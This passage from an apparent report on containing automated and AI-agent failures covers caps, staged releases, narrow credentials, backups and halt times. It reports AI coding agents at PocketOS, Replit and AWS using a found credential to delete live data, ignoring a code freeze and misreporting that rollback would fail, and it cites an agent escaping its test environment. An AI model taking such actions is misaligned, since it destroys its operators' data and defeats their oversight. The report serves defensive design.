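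| Still live when the trader cancelled | $24.6 billion | The trader |
| Sold | $1.4 billion | Nothing |

In its shorter summary of the case, the FCA says the firm's controls blocked $255 billion, the total of the first two rows. The $7 billion was stopped partly by luck, because those markets would have been open on another day.

The $248 billion of orders blocked by the hard limits also overstates the sales they prevented, because the algorithm would have sold only a small part of those orders before the trader noticed. It sold about 0.7% of the $189 billion of orders it received. If it had sold the same share of the blocked orders, sales would have been about $1.8 billion higher. This rough estimate suggests that the hard limits cut the amount sold by more than half.

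The algorithm's slow pace probably mattered more. It was designed to spread the orders over the rest of the day, and in just under 14 minutes it sold an average of about $100 million a minute. If the trader had chosen a method that sent everything to the market at once, there might have been little left to cancel. No one can say how much the pacing saved, since buyers could hardly have absorbed $189 billion of shares at any price. The algorithm normally paced its orders this way, and Citigroup was fortunate that the pacing also gave people time to react.

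Automatic limits suspended 242 of the 284 orders, mostly because the system was sending messages too quickly. Staff could release suspended orders, so these limits were less final than the hard limits on order size. The suspensions also came only after trading had begun, and nearly every order had been partly filled by the end.

The trader discovered the mistake at 09:07 while checking a colleague's booking, and cancelled the orders at 09:10:30 after several attempts. Neither of the teams monitoring trading had raised the alarm. The cancellation ended trading in the $24.6 billion of orders still live. At the average pace, each extra minute would have added $100 million of sales, although the suspensions had probably slowed the pace by then.

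Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade, or about 3.4% of the value sold. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes. The two regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

Within two weeks the firm introduced a $4 billion hard limit on baskets in London and lowered the limit on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million. The lower order limit alone would still have allowed a basket of $87 billion. The basket limit is much tighter, but at 69 times the size of the intended trade, it stops only very large mistakes. A trader who typed one extra zero would create a $580 million basket, well within the limit.

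### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. A machine-learning model scores how likely each request is to come from a bot, using features, or traits of the request, listed in a file. Every five minutes, Cloudflare's systems built a new version of this file and sent it to the whole network so that the model could keep up with attackers.

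On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on a database, and the query that built the feature file for the company's bot-detection model began to return duplicate rows. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software had room for 200, according to the company's post-mortem (Cloudflare, 2025). The new file exceeded that limit and crashed the software that routed traffic, so visitors to many websites saw error pages. On an older version of the software, traffic still flowed, but the model gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real visitors.

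The 200-feature limit was also a hard limit, meant to keep the software from using too much memory. The programmers had not given the software a safe way to handle a file that exceeded the limit, so a bad file caused an outage.

The fault also reached services that had nothing to do with bots, including a storage service for developers and a login service, because they depended on the same routing software. Many customers could not log in to Cloudflare's dashboard, where they might have changed their own settings. The first errors appeared at 11:28, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, after engineers stopped the production of new files and sent out an earlier one.

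On 5 December a change to a security tool caused another outage, which affected 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. Two weeks later Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a plan called "Fail Small" and explained that both outages followed configuration changes that reached the network within seconds. Cloudflare already released new software in stages, but it did not do the same for configuration, the settings and data files that the software reads.

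### Releasing changes in stages

In a staged release, a change reaches a few users first and spreads only if it works. At Cloudflare, the team responsible for a service decides beforehand which measurements will show that a release has failed, how the change should spread and what should happen if it goes wrong. New software goes first to the company's own employees, then to a growing share of customers, starting with those on free plans. The release system checks the measurements at each step. If they show a failure, it automatically restores the previous version and can alert the team.

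Cloudflare's *Code Orange* update of May 2026 reported that the company had finished the programme and that most internal configuration changes now went out in this way. Cloudflare expects that a repeat of the November fault would affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. This is plausible because crashes show up in the measurements almost immediately, but a drill with a deliberately oversized file would be stronger evidence than the company's own prediction.

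Staged release works less well for faults that take time to appear. Suppose the retailer gives a new version of its refund agent to 1% of customers for an hour, to 10% for the next hour and then to everyone. If an alarm detects a fault after 20 minutes, only 1% of customers have been exposed. If the fault takes three hours to show, all customers have been exposed for at least an hour. A wrong refund looks much like a right one and may be noticed only in the monthly accounts. An AI agent that makes such decisions may therefore need stages lasting weeks or a quicker way of checking its work. The early group also has to resemble the rest of the customers, because a fault that affects only businesses will not appear in a trial on households.

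Cloudflare has also prepared for bad files that reach a machine anyway. If the software cannot read a new file, it keeps using the last one that worked. If there is no old file to use, the bot detector "fails open", so traffic passes without a proper check. That makes sense for Cloudflare, whose customers would rather admit some bots than lose all their visitors. A payment cap should usually fail closed and block payments until someone repairs it. Keeping the old file does not help if the software can read the new one but its contents are wrong, so the release system has to catch that problem from the measurements.

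Cloudflare caused another outage in February 2026 while working on Fail Small. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe an automated task that should have removed only the blocks of internet addresses customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. Because of a bug, it received the full list and started deleting everything on it. An engineer stopped the task after 50 minutes, when about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks had gone offline. At that rate, it would have finished the list in a little over three hours.

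As at Citigroup, the slow pace left time for a person to step in. But nothing checked the results of one batch of deletions before the next began. Cloudflare had not yet brought this system under its new release process. It now plans an automatic circuit breaker to halt changes that happen too fast or too broadly.

### Choosing the level of a cap

The retailer must weigh the cost of blocking proper refunds against the loss avoided when it sets its cap. Suppose it pays about $30,000 in proper refunds on a normal day and $80,000 on each of the ten busiest days after Christmas. It expects a runaway fault once every two years, which would cost $400,000 without a cap.

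A daily cap of $100,000 would block no legitimate refunds and would save at least $300,000 per incident, or $150,000 a year on average. Lowering the cap to $50,000 would save up to another $25,000 a year, but would also delay $30,000 of legitimate refunds on each of the ten busy days, or $300,000 a year. If each delayed refund costs the retailer 10% of its value in staff time and lost business, the delays would cost $30,000 a year, more than the lower cap would save. At 5%, they would cost $15,000 a year, and the lower cap would be worthwhile.

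In general, an organisation should keep lowering a cap until the next reduction would cost more in blocked work than it would save in losses. An organisation that could not survive a large loss should set the cap lower still. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends the tightest limits that still let an agent do its task. This is a sensible starting point, but if those limits still allow a larger loss than the organisation can bear, it should change the task.

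Even a carefully designed system can block harmless work. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) tested a guard that checks AI agents' cryptocurrency trades and refuses any that could lose more than 3%. The guard refused three harmless trades of about $100,000 to $117,000 each. They would have lost only 2.2% to 2.6%, but the guard calculated their losses using the worst price within a set range, which put them over the limit. The designers could let such trades through by raising the limit or narrowing the range, but an attacker could then take more from each trade.

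The retailer could avoid most of this trade-off by setting the cap at $50,000 for most of the year and $100,000 after Christmas, but somebody would have to raise it on time and remember to lower it again.

### Who may raise it

A firm can set limits but fail to control who changes them. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup traders changed the maximum size in a system that quotes prices to clients about 985 times, including 31 increases, without the approval the firm's own rules required. The PRA found that the traders did not know they needed it.

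Another limit suspended trading in a share once its price had moved too far. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when markets were volatile at the start of the pandemic, and nobody reviewed it again until after the mistaken order of May 2022. At 15%, the limit suspended only eight of the resulting orders. The FCA found that a 5% threshold would have suspended more of them and reduced the amount sold.

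The person who approves an increase in the cap should not be someone whose work it restricts, and every temporary increase should have an end date, after which the old cap returns automatically. Anyone responsible for the system should be free to lower the cap at once. If the system is an AI agent, its login should not have permission to change the cap at all.

Soft limits need similar attention, because each override in effect raises the limit slightly with only the user's approval. Internal auditors reported in 2020 that nobody at Citigroup's share-trading business in the region was checking whether traders' overrides were appropriate. If users override almost every warning, the limit is probably set at the wrong level, or they have stopped reading the warnings.

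A cap can also stop working without anyone deciding to remove it. Before the flood of a million orders in 2021, staff had asked for one duplicated check to be switched off, and a software bug disabled several other controls along with it. These included the control against duplicate orders, which therefore could not send an alert. After any change to the system, somebody should send an oversized order through a test copy to confirm that the cap still blocks it.

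### Splitting one action into many

In Chandoor's example, the user who asks for ten refunds of $50 is trying to avoid review, but people also split large actions without bad intentions. In May 2018 an exchange rejected a Citigroup order because it exceeded the exchange's limit of €20 million per order. The limit did not restrict the total that staff could trade, so they split the order in two. They bought 2 million shares in the closing auction but were too late to buy the remaining 1.5 million, and they did not see in time that the exchange had also rejected the matching sale. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

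*Proof-Gated Signing* includes a test in which an attacker deliberately spread losses across a series of bad trades by an agent. Each trade lost about 1.8%, within the 3% limit, so a check on single trades could not stop them. The guard also kept a running total of losses and refused further trades once the total reached a set budget. In the nine versions of the attack where trades went through, this held the attacker's gain to between $4,530 and $4,760. Without the guard, the attacker gained between $5,700 and $10,800. The budget restarted with each new session, so an attacker could gain more by repeating the attack in later sessions.

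Daily caps have the same weakness. If the retailer's count resets at midnight, an agent that develops a fault at 11.50 p.m. can pay out up to $100,000 before midnight and another $100,000 soon after. A cap on the total paid out over the previous 24 hours prevents this.

When work is split among several agents, their combined exposure can also exceed what a company can tolerate, even if each agent stays within its own limit. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) imagines a company with fifty purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. The company can tolerate $250,000 of exposure in a day, and on most days the agents stay well below that because they buy at different times. Then a single price alert prompts all fifty to buy at once, and they commit the company to as much as $2.5 million without any agent breaking its limit. The paper proposes a shared account that covers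 all the agents and is charged before each purchase goes ahead. This account would not restrain other companies whose agents respond to the same alert.

Agents that hand work to other agents raise a similar problem. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives each agent a budget for the damage it could do and reduces that budget before every action. An agent that hands on a task can pass along no more than what remains of its budget, and the paper proves that this keeps the possible damage from growing along a chain of agents. If one agent hands tasks to ten others at the same time, all ten need to draw on the same budget, or each could use the full remainder.

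If the agents share an account, a single faulty one can use up the whole allowance in the morning and leave the other 49 unable to buy anything for the rest of the day. The company may therefore also want a daily cap for each agent, low enough that one fault cannot exhaust the account.

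## Limiting what an AI agent can reach and making its actions reversible

When an AI agent can issue a command that deletes a company's customer records, the loss depends mostly on which systems the agent can reach and whether anyone can undo what it does there. A cap on refunds limits the loss from a long run of wrong payments, but it doesn't limit the loss from a single command like that.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

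PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent made by Cursor and running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, the agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It looked for a credential that would allow the deletion and found one in an unrelated file. The volume turned out to hold both the live database and its backups, and the agent deleted them in nine seconds.

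The credential was a token, a string of characters that a program sends in place of a password. PocketOS had created it to add and remove web domains, and Crane did not know that it could also delete live data. The agent sent the deletion command through Railway's API, the interface other programs use to give Railway instructions. The API carried it out immediately, whereas Railway's website would have delayed the same deletion by 48 hours.

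### What PocketOS got back

On the Saturday, Crane wrote that the newest usable backup was three months old. PocketOS had restored it and was helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while renters turned up to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

Railway recovered the deleted data within about two days. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both confirmed this. Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer had all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently full. The final loss was therefore a weekend of disruption and a good deal of staff time for PocketOS and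 its customers. Some accounts leave out the recovery, including an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which lists "significant data loss".

Cooper told Leib that the restoration took 30 minutes once Railway's team was in touch with Crane. If so, most of the outage was spent reaching someone who could start the restoration.

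PocketOS could not have counted on this rescue. Railway keeps offsite copies of customers' data in case of disasters such as a data centre failure, but eleven days earlier a Railway employee had told another customer that a deletion was immediate and permanent. That customer had deleted the wrong volume through the same API (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A governance review should not count a backup that the organisation does not know about and has never tried to restore. The earlier case also shows that a person could make the same mistake as the agent, with the same lack of protection.

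### Why an instruction in a prompt is not a containment control

PocketOS had given its agent written rules, and Cursor had added its own. One rule, as the agent later quoted it, banned destructive "git" commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule did not literally cover deleting a storage volume, though a human colleague would have understood that it applied there too.

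When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. This list, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a model writes such explanations after the action and they may not match what caused it.

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent ignored instructions and deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the system, Fortune (2025) reports. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using the agent to build an app. SaaStr counted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 of companies in the database, and eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. Replit had no way to enforce the freeze, so it was only an instruction.

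The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data anyway. The agent also said it had destroyed months of work, although SaaStr had been building the app for only nine days. After a failure, staff should follow a written recovery procedure and check the backups themselves, because the agent's account of the damage may be wrong.

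An instruction works only if the model follows it, and a model that misreads its task may misread the instruction too. Suppose an instruction cuts the chance that an agent tries to delete live data from one task in 1,000 to one in 10,000. Over 50,000 tasks a year, the organisation can expect five attempts instead of fifty, but each of the five can still destroy everything within the agent's reach. If the agent's credential does not allow deletion, the host rejects all five.

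Reviewers can test any control that a supplier describes as a guardrail by asking whether it would still work if the agent ignored all its instructions.

### Narrow credentials

A narrow credential gives an agent access only to the systems its task requires, permits only the necessary kinds of action and expires soon after the task is done. The retailer's refund agent needs to read orders and request refunds, but not to delete orders or change a customer's bank details.

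Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a more limited token. Crane wrote that every Railway token carries full powers. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offers tokens limited to one workspace, or to one project and environment, and that PocketOS's token had account-wide access partly because the set-up process did not make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging would have prevented this deletion. But PocketOS wanted the token to manage web domains, presumably including live ones, and Abdelwahab mentions limits only on which projects a token can access, not on what it can do there. Crane's request for tokens limited by type of action therefore still seems justified.

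The PocketOS agent used a token that nobody had given it. An agent effectively has the permissions of every credential it can find, so it should run on a machine or in an account that holds only the credentials meant for it. Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through a Railway service that keeps no tokens on the user's disk and offers a fixed set of tools. The fixed set helps only if none of its tools can do serious damage and the agent has no other way to access Railway, so Abdelwahab's claim that this setup makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. The PocketOS agent got past the protections on Railway's website by using the API.

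### The Kiro outage at AWS

Agents often work with the permissions of the person using them. This contributed to an outage in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Citing four people familiar with the matter, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a system used by customers. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro deleted the system's environment to rebuild it, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Financial Times also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as their operators, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

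Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. The interruption, which Amazon called brief, affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer enquiries about it. It also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The newspaper reported a second outage involving an AI tool, but Amazon denies that this outage affected AWS.

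The two accounts differ more about blame than about what went wrong with the controls. Amazon is probably right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but estimates of failure probability also depend on whether an engineer would have chosen to. Both accounts suggest that excessive permissions made the failure more severe. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. An agent should also have its own identity, with fewer permissions than the engineer who starts it.

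Amazon reasoned similarly about a later group of incidents, saying that only one involved AI and that its systems had let a user's error have a broader impact than it should have (Fortune, 2026). Amazon's account describes a containment problem, whether a person or an AI made the error.

| | PocketOS | Replit | Kiro at AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent deleted | Live database and the backups stored with it | Live database of a new app | Environment of a cost-tracking service, according to the Financial Times |
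| Final loss | About two days without current records, and staff time | Staff time | A reported 13 hours of one service in one region, which Amazon calls brief |
| What limited the loss | The host's offsite backups | A rollback | Probably the separation between regions |
| What did not prevent the deletion | Written rules | Written rules and a code freeze | Kiro's default of asking for authorisation |

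At PocketOS and Replit, the deletions finished before anyone could have intervened, but the losses stayed small because copies of the data survived. Three publicised cases are too few to show how often copies survive, and companies that lost everything may have less reason to talk about it.

### Separating test systems from live ones

The Replit agent could delete live data during development because the test and live versions of the app shared a database, which SaaStr had not realised. The Stack (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, began introducing separate databases within days.

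Replit now gives each published app its own live database. The agent cannot modify this database, but it can view live data through a read-only copy. This is a much stronger safeguard than a warning in capitals, because any attempt to change the live database fails, whatever the agent has concluded about its task.

Replit's agent can still damage live data indirectly. When a user publishes a new version of an app, any changes the agent made to the structure of the test database are also applied to the live one. If the agent has removed a column from a table, publishing can delete the live data in that column. Replit flags such changes, lets the user try them on a copy and waits for approval. The agent also writes the published app's code, which has access to the live database, so a bug in that code could damage the data. The user needs backups for that case.

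Separating an AI agent from other systems limits harm only if the agent can't cross the boundary. In the July 2026 case at Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent left its test environment and was inside Hugging Face's network for days before the company contained the intrusion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI finds evidence other AI agents escaped containment* (2026).

### Delayed deletion and enforced confirmation

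Some agents need to delete data. Delayed deletion makes this safer by hiding the data and erasing it only after a waiting period. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to cover backups and deletions made through the API. Replit keeps a removed live database for seven days.

The waiting period before a deletion becomes permanent has to be longer than the time it takes to notice the mistake. If an agent deletes an archive at five o'clock on a Friday, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday afternoon, before most offices reopen. The agent must also be unable to shorten the delay or empty the recycle bin.

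Delayed deletion may not protect against changes made inside a database. A few weeks after the PocketOS incident, another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, asked for help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* after a command inside the database had deleted bookings, customer details and financial records. According to the accepted reply on Railway's forum, the safeguards from the PocketOS case did not apply because the volume itself was intact. An agent with a login to the database could do the same damage. The delay also does not protect a record that is overwritten with wrong information, since nothing has been deleted.

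Another option is to require confirmation before the deletion starts. Crane wants confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the request by text message or email. Typing the name would add little protection, because an agent that can send the command can usually look up the name too. Email approval is also weak if the agent can read the user's inbox. The approval should come from a separate device or login that the agent cannot use, and the host should refuse the command without it.

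Kiro's request for authorisation is easier to bypass because users can choose which actions need it. An organisation that relies on such a setting should lock it for live systems. People may also approve requests without reading them.

### Backups the agent cannot touch

A backup in the same volume as the original is lost if the volume is deleted. Crane argues that such a backup protects against nothing that matters, but it could have helped docrocket-mad, whose volume was still there. The organisation needs at least one further copy in a different account, protected by a credential that no agent can find. Ideally, the storage system should prevent anyone, including an administrator, from changing or deleting that copy before a set date.

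A live duplicate, such as the read-only copy that Replit's agent uses, does not count as a backup because it follows the live database closely and would soon reproduce a deletion.

The time between backups determines how much data a deletion can permanently destroy. If a retailer copies its database at midnight, a deletion at four in the afternoon loses sixteen hours of orders. Hourly copies would limit the loss to an hour of orders at most.

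How long the retailer keeps each backup matters more when an agent makes plausible mistakes. Suppose the refund agent spends three weeks marking delivered goods as returned before staff notice the problem in the monthly accounts. If the retailer keeps backups for only 14 days, every backup contains wrong records. It needs either some older backups or a log of each change and the value it replaced, which would let it reverse only the agent's edits.

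Staff should regularly restore a backup to a spare system, time the process and check that the restored records are complete. In Replit's case, the first real test of the rollback came after the deletion, when the agent had already reported that the rollback would fail.

### Sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them

The organisation can start with a list of the actions that its agent's credentials allow. For each action, somebody should write down how to undo it, who would have to cooperate, how much it would cost and how long it can still be undone. They should then try each undo procedure on a test system, because it may not work as written.

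The same action can belong in different classes depending on how the agent performs it. Before Railway's change, customers could undo a volume deletion for 48 hours if it was made on the website, but as far as they knew, a deletion made through the API was permanent. Organisations should classify an action by the agent's easiest route to the worst result.

Errors also become harder to reverse as their number grows. A clerk can correct one wrong customer record in three minutes, but correcting 10,000 by hand would take 500 hours. The organisation should therefore estimate the cost of reversing the most actions the agent could take within its caps before someone noticed.

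| Class | Test | Rule | Retailer's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The organisation can restore the earlier state by itself, at little cost, for longer than it would take to notice a mistake | The agent may act alone if a log it cannot alter records the earlier state | Changing a product description |
| Reversible at a cost | The organisation can undo the action, but with noticeable expense, delay or help from others | The agent may act alone up to a cap, set so that the organisation can afford to undo everything below it; a person approves the rest | Cancelling an order with a supplier who will reinstate it for a fee |
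| Irreversible | Nobody can undo the effects at acceptable cost, or the chance to do so ends before anyone would notice | The agent may only propose the action; a person approves it, and a separate system with its own credential carries it out | Permanently erasing customer records |

If an irreversible action happens too often for people to approve each instance, the organisation can try to make it reversible, for example by adding a delay before it takes effect. If that isn't possible, the organisation should cap the potential loss at an amount it is prepared to bear, or remove the agent's ability to take the action.

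An agent that can both read a record and email outsiders can disclose the record, and no backup can reverse a disclosure. The organisation should classify such combinations of permissions as well as single actions, because reading a record changes nothing and so looks harmless when considered alone.

### Payments and messages

The retailer cannot reverse a refund once the money has reached the customer, and can only ask for it back. It will not want a person to approve every $30 refund, so it should set a daily cap that assumes none of the money will be returned, even if it usually recovers some. Holding approved refunds until the end of the day gives staff time to cancel them. The payment system can also limit each refund to the card that paid for the order, which stops an agent from redirecting the money.

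Restoring a database can make payment errors worse. Suppose the retailer's agent corrupts the order records on Monday afternoon, and staff restore the copy from that morning. The 300 refunds the retailer paid at midday, averaging $60, are now missing from its records. When the agent restarts, it finds 300 requests recorded as unpaid and may pay the same customers another $18,000. PocketOS had a related problem when it restored its three-month-old backup. Its newer customers no longer had accounts in the database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

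Before restarting an agent, staff should compare the restored records with those of the bank or payment company. Each refund should also carry a reference number that the payment system accepts only once. The list of used numbers has to be kept outside the database that staff might restore, or the restore will erase the numbers used since the backup.

Messages are harder to contain because there is no obvious unit for measuring the loss they cause. Air Canada had to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave them a wrong answer. The same answer sent to 50,000 customers could create 50,000 claims. A limit on the number of recipients would keep such a mistake small, and fixed templates would let the agent fill in an order number but not invent a returns policy. For messages that need free text, the agent can prepare a draft for a person to send.

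A short delay in the outbox also helps if an automatic check or a person is likely to spot the error before the message goes out. After that, the retailer can only send a correction, so it should keep a record of who received which message where the agent cannot delete it.

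## Detecting a failure and stopping the system in time

A cap limits the loss a fault can cause. Below the cap, the loss usually depends on how long the system keeps acting before the organisation stops it.

### The cost of each minute

Within the time to halt, detection lasts until a person or a program recognises that something is wrong, decision until someone orders a stop, and shutdown until the system has actually stopped acting. If a fault loses money at a steady rate, the loss from the incident is:

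Loss = loss rate × time to halt + loss after the halt

Suppose the retailer's refund agent pays out $10,000 a minute in wrong refunds. The alarm reaches the duty manager after 25 minutes, the manager spends 12 minutes confirming that the refunds are wrong, and cutting off the agent takes another 3. By then the agent has paid out $400,000, and another $20,000 that it had already scheduled goes out afterwards, bringing the total to $420,000. Halving the detection time would save $125,000, but a stop button that worked instantly would save only $30,000.

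An average time to halt can hide the worst incidents. If staff stop nine out of ten faults in 10 minutes each, but the tenth starts at night and runs for eight hours, the average is 57 minutes and that one fault causes more than four-fifths of the loss. A board estimating what one fault could cost should use the eight hours rather than the average.

The formula does not help when the loss happens all at once, as in the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. Losses can also accelerate. A faulty program that keeps buying the same share pushes up the price, so each purchase costs more than the last. If the loss grows with the square of the time, stopping the program in half the time cuts the loss by three-quarters. An estimate based on the average loss per minute will therefore understate what an early stop saves.

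In other cases, stopping the system faster saves less than the formula predicts. Once the refund agent has reached its daily cap, stopping it saves nothing more that day. When an agent approves bad loans, the losses come months later, when borrowers stop paying, so the bank has to count the bad loans approved each hour and estimate their eventual cost.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, SMARS, the order-routing system of the large American stockbroker Knight Capital, flooded the market with unintended orders. SMARS was conventional trading software, not AI, but regulators documented the timing of the failure and the response in unusual detail. The main record is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled the case. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the order's findings.

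SMARS took customers' orders and split each into smaller ones for the exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg originally counted the shares bought or sold, so that SMARS would stop when it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

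In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. It reused a flag (a marker on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second technician to check. Knight had installed the code on a few servers at a time from 27 July, but this gave little protection because the orders that would trigger the code began only at the launch.

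The first sign of trouble came at 8.01 a.m., and by the time the market opened at 9.30, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff did not generally read them as they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer counted completed trades and so kept sending orders. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. It eventually lost over $460 million on these positions.

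Senior staff saw a large position building as the market opened, so detection probably took little of the 45 minutes. But their monitoring screen did not show the limits that applied, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The position was in an account that collected unmatched trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the position came from. Knight also had no procedure for such an incident, and its technology team looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading.

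The team then removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly. The new code was not at fault, and after its removal further customer orders set off Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC concluded that technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. Assuming the position grew at a steady pace, it passed $2 million within the first second. A limit that low might also have interrupted trading on ordinary days. On the same assumption, a $200 million limit connected to an automatic stop would have halted SMARS in less than a minute and a half, at a cost of roughly $14 million. Knight already used automatic stops in one trading group, where certain strategies shut down when they exceeded their profit-and-loss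 limits.

### What a five-minute halt might have saved

In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah apply their formula to Knight's $440 million loss. They set the loss equal to P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million, where P(F) is the probability of failure for each software release, 0.9 is their score for Knight's level of automation, and $500 million is their estimate of the most Knight could have lost. This gives a P(F) of about 98%.

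One event cannot support that figure. The formula gives an average over all releases, including those that go well, but Knight lost the $440 million on one release that went badly. A firm whose releases fail once in a thousand could have lost as much when one failed. To estimate the failure probability, Srivastava and Sah would need to know how many similar releases Knight had made without trouble. With the SEC's figure of $460 million for the loss, their method gives a probability of 102%, which is impossible. They also treat the automation score as the propagation probability, although their bank example pairs a score of 0.9 with a propagation probability of 0.85.

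Their scenario for better oversight combines human approval of abnormal orders with a switch that halts trading within five minutes. They assume that this would lower the propagation probability to 0.15, which gives an expected loss of 0.98 × 0.15 × $500 million, or about $74 million. A linear estimate gives a lower figure. If the $440 million loss had grown evenly over 45 minutes, at about $9.8 million a minute, a halt after five minutes would have limited it to about $49 million.

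These estimates describe very different risks for Knight. The $74 million is roughly the average of a 15% chance of losing $500 million and an 85% chance of losing nothing. The linear estimate is a loss of $49 million every time the fault occurs, which is closer to how a five-minute halt works. The SEC found that the actual loss left Knight with significant problems meeting its capital requirements. A firm in that position should much prefer a certain loss of $49 million to a 15% chance of losing $500 million.

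Even $49 million may be too high, because the losses probably accelerated. The SEC's order does not give the time when the technology team removed the new code. Suppose they removed it after 20 minutes, and Knight then lost money eight times as fast because eight servers were faulty instead of one. Knight would have lost $2 million a minute at first and $16 million a minute afterwards, for the same total of $440 million. A halt after five minutes would have limited the loss to $10 million.

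In Srivastava and Sah's scenario for better testing, the failure probability falls from 98% to 10%, and the expected loss falls to $45 million. That loss is lower than both their own estimate and the linear estimate for better oversight. The result does not support their conclusion that Knight should have moved money from model accuracy to deployment controls. It also does not show that testing was the better choice, because they assumed the size of both improvements. Combining a 10% chance of failure with a five-minute halt would reduce the expected loss to about $5 million.

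The SEC's findings are more useful here. A simple second check of the installation would have cost very little and could have revealed the missed server and prevented the incident. An automatic stop would probably have cost more, but it would also have worked against faults a second technician could not have seen.

### An alarm that nobody heard

In July 2026 an alarm at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, detected a fault within minutes but did nothing to stop it. AWS's billing software, again not an AI system, had begun showing customers absurd estimates of what they owed, some over a quadrillion dollars. The estimates did not affect actual bills. The Stack (2026) quotes AWS's account of the timing, and IsDown's *Inaccurate Estimated Billing Data* (2026) preserves the updates AWS posted during the incident. All times below are Pacific.

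| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 July, 7.38 p.m. | Wrong estimates begin to appear |
| 7.46 p.m. | Alarms detect the abnormal costs but neither halt the calculation nor alert engineers |
| 17 July, 12.19 a.m. | Complaints from customers alert AWS |
| 3.52 a.m. | AWS reports that it has paused the calculation |
| 7.53 a.m. | AWS reports that undoing a recent change has not solved the problem |
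| Noon | AWS traces the fault to a configuration change |
| 18 July, 6.00 a.m. | AWS stops showing wrong estimates, by its later account |

The alarms took eight minutes to detect the fault. People at AWS learned of it more than four and a half hours later, and took up to another three and a half hours to pause the calculation. If the alarms had halted the calculation automatically, it would have stopped after about eight minutes instead of about eight hours. AWS says it has corrected the alarms to halt processing immediately and notify its engineers.

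An alarm that alerts people can also work quickly. When a major AWS outage began late on 19 October 2025, an alert called in the response team within minutes, according to the engineering newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer. AWS reports that its engineers had found the source after 50 minutes. However, that fault was easy to notice because it affected more than a hundred services.

Much of the harm from the billing error came after the pause. Customers who already had inflated estimates kept seeing them for the roughly 26 hours AWS took to recalculate the figures. The wrong data had also reached other companies' software. DoiT (2026), which sells tools for managing cloud costs, warned that its customers might see false alerts. Cloudability, another such service, expected its own correction to take 24 hours longer than AWS's (*AWS*, 2026). A complete estimate of an incident's harm has to include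 this cleanup period.

### Detecting failures in AI systems

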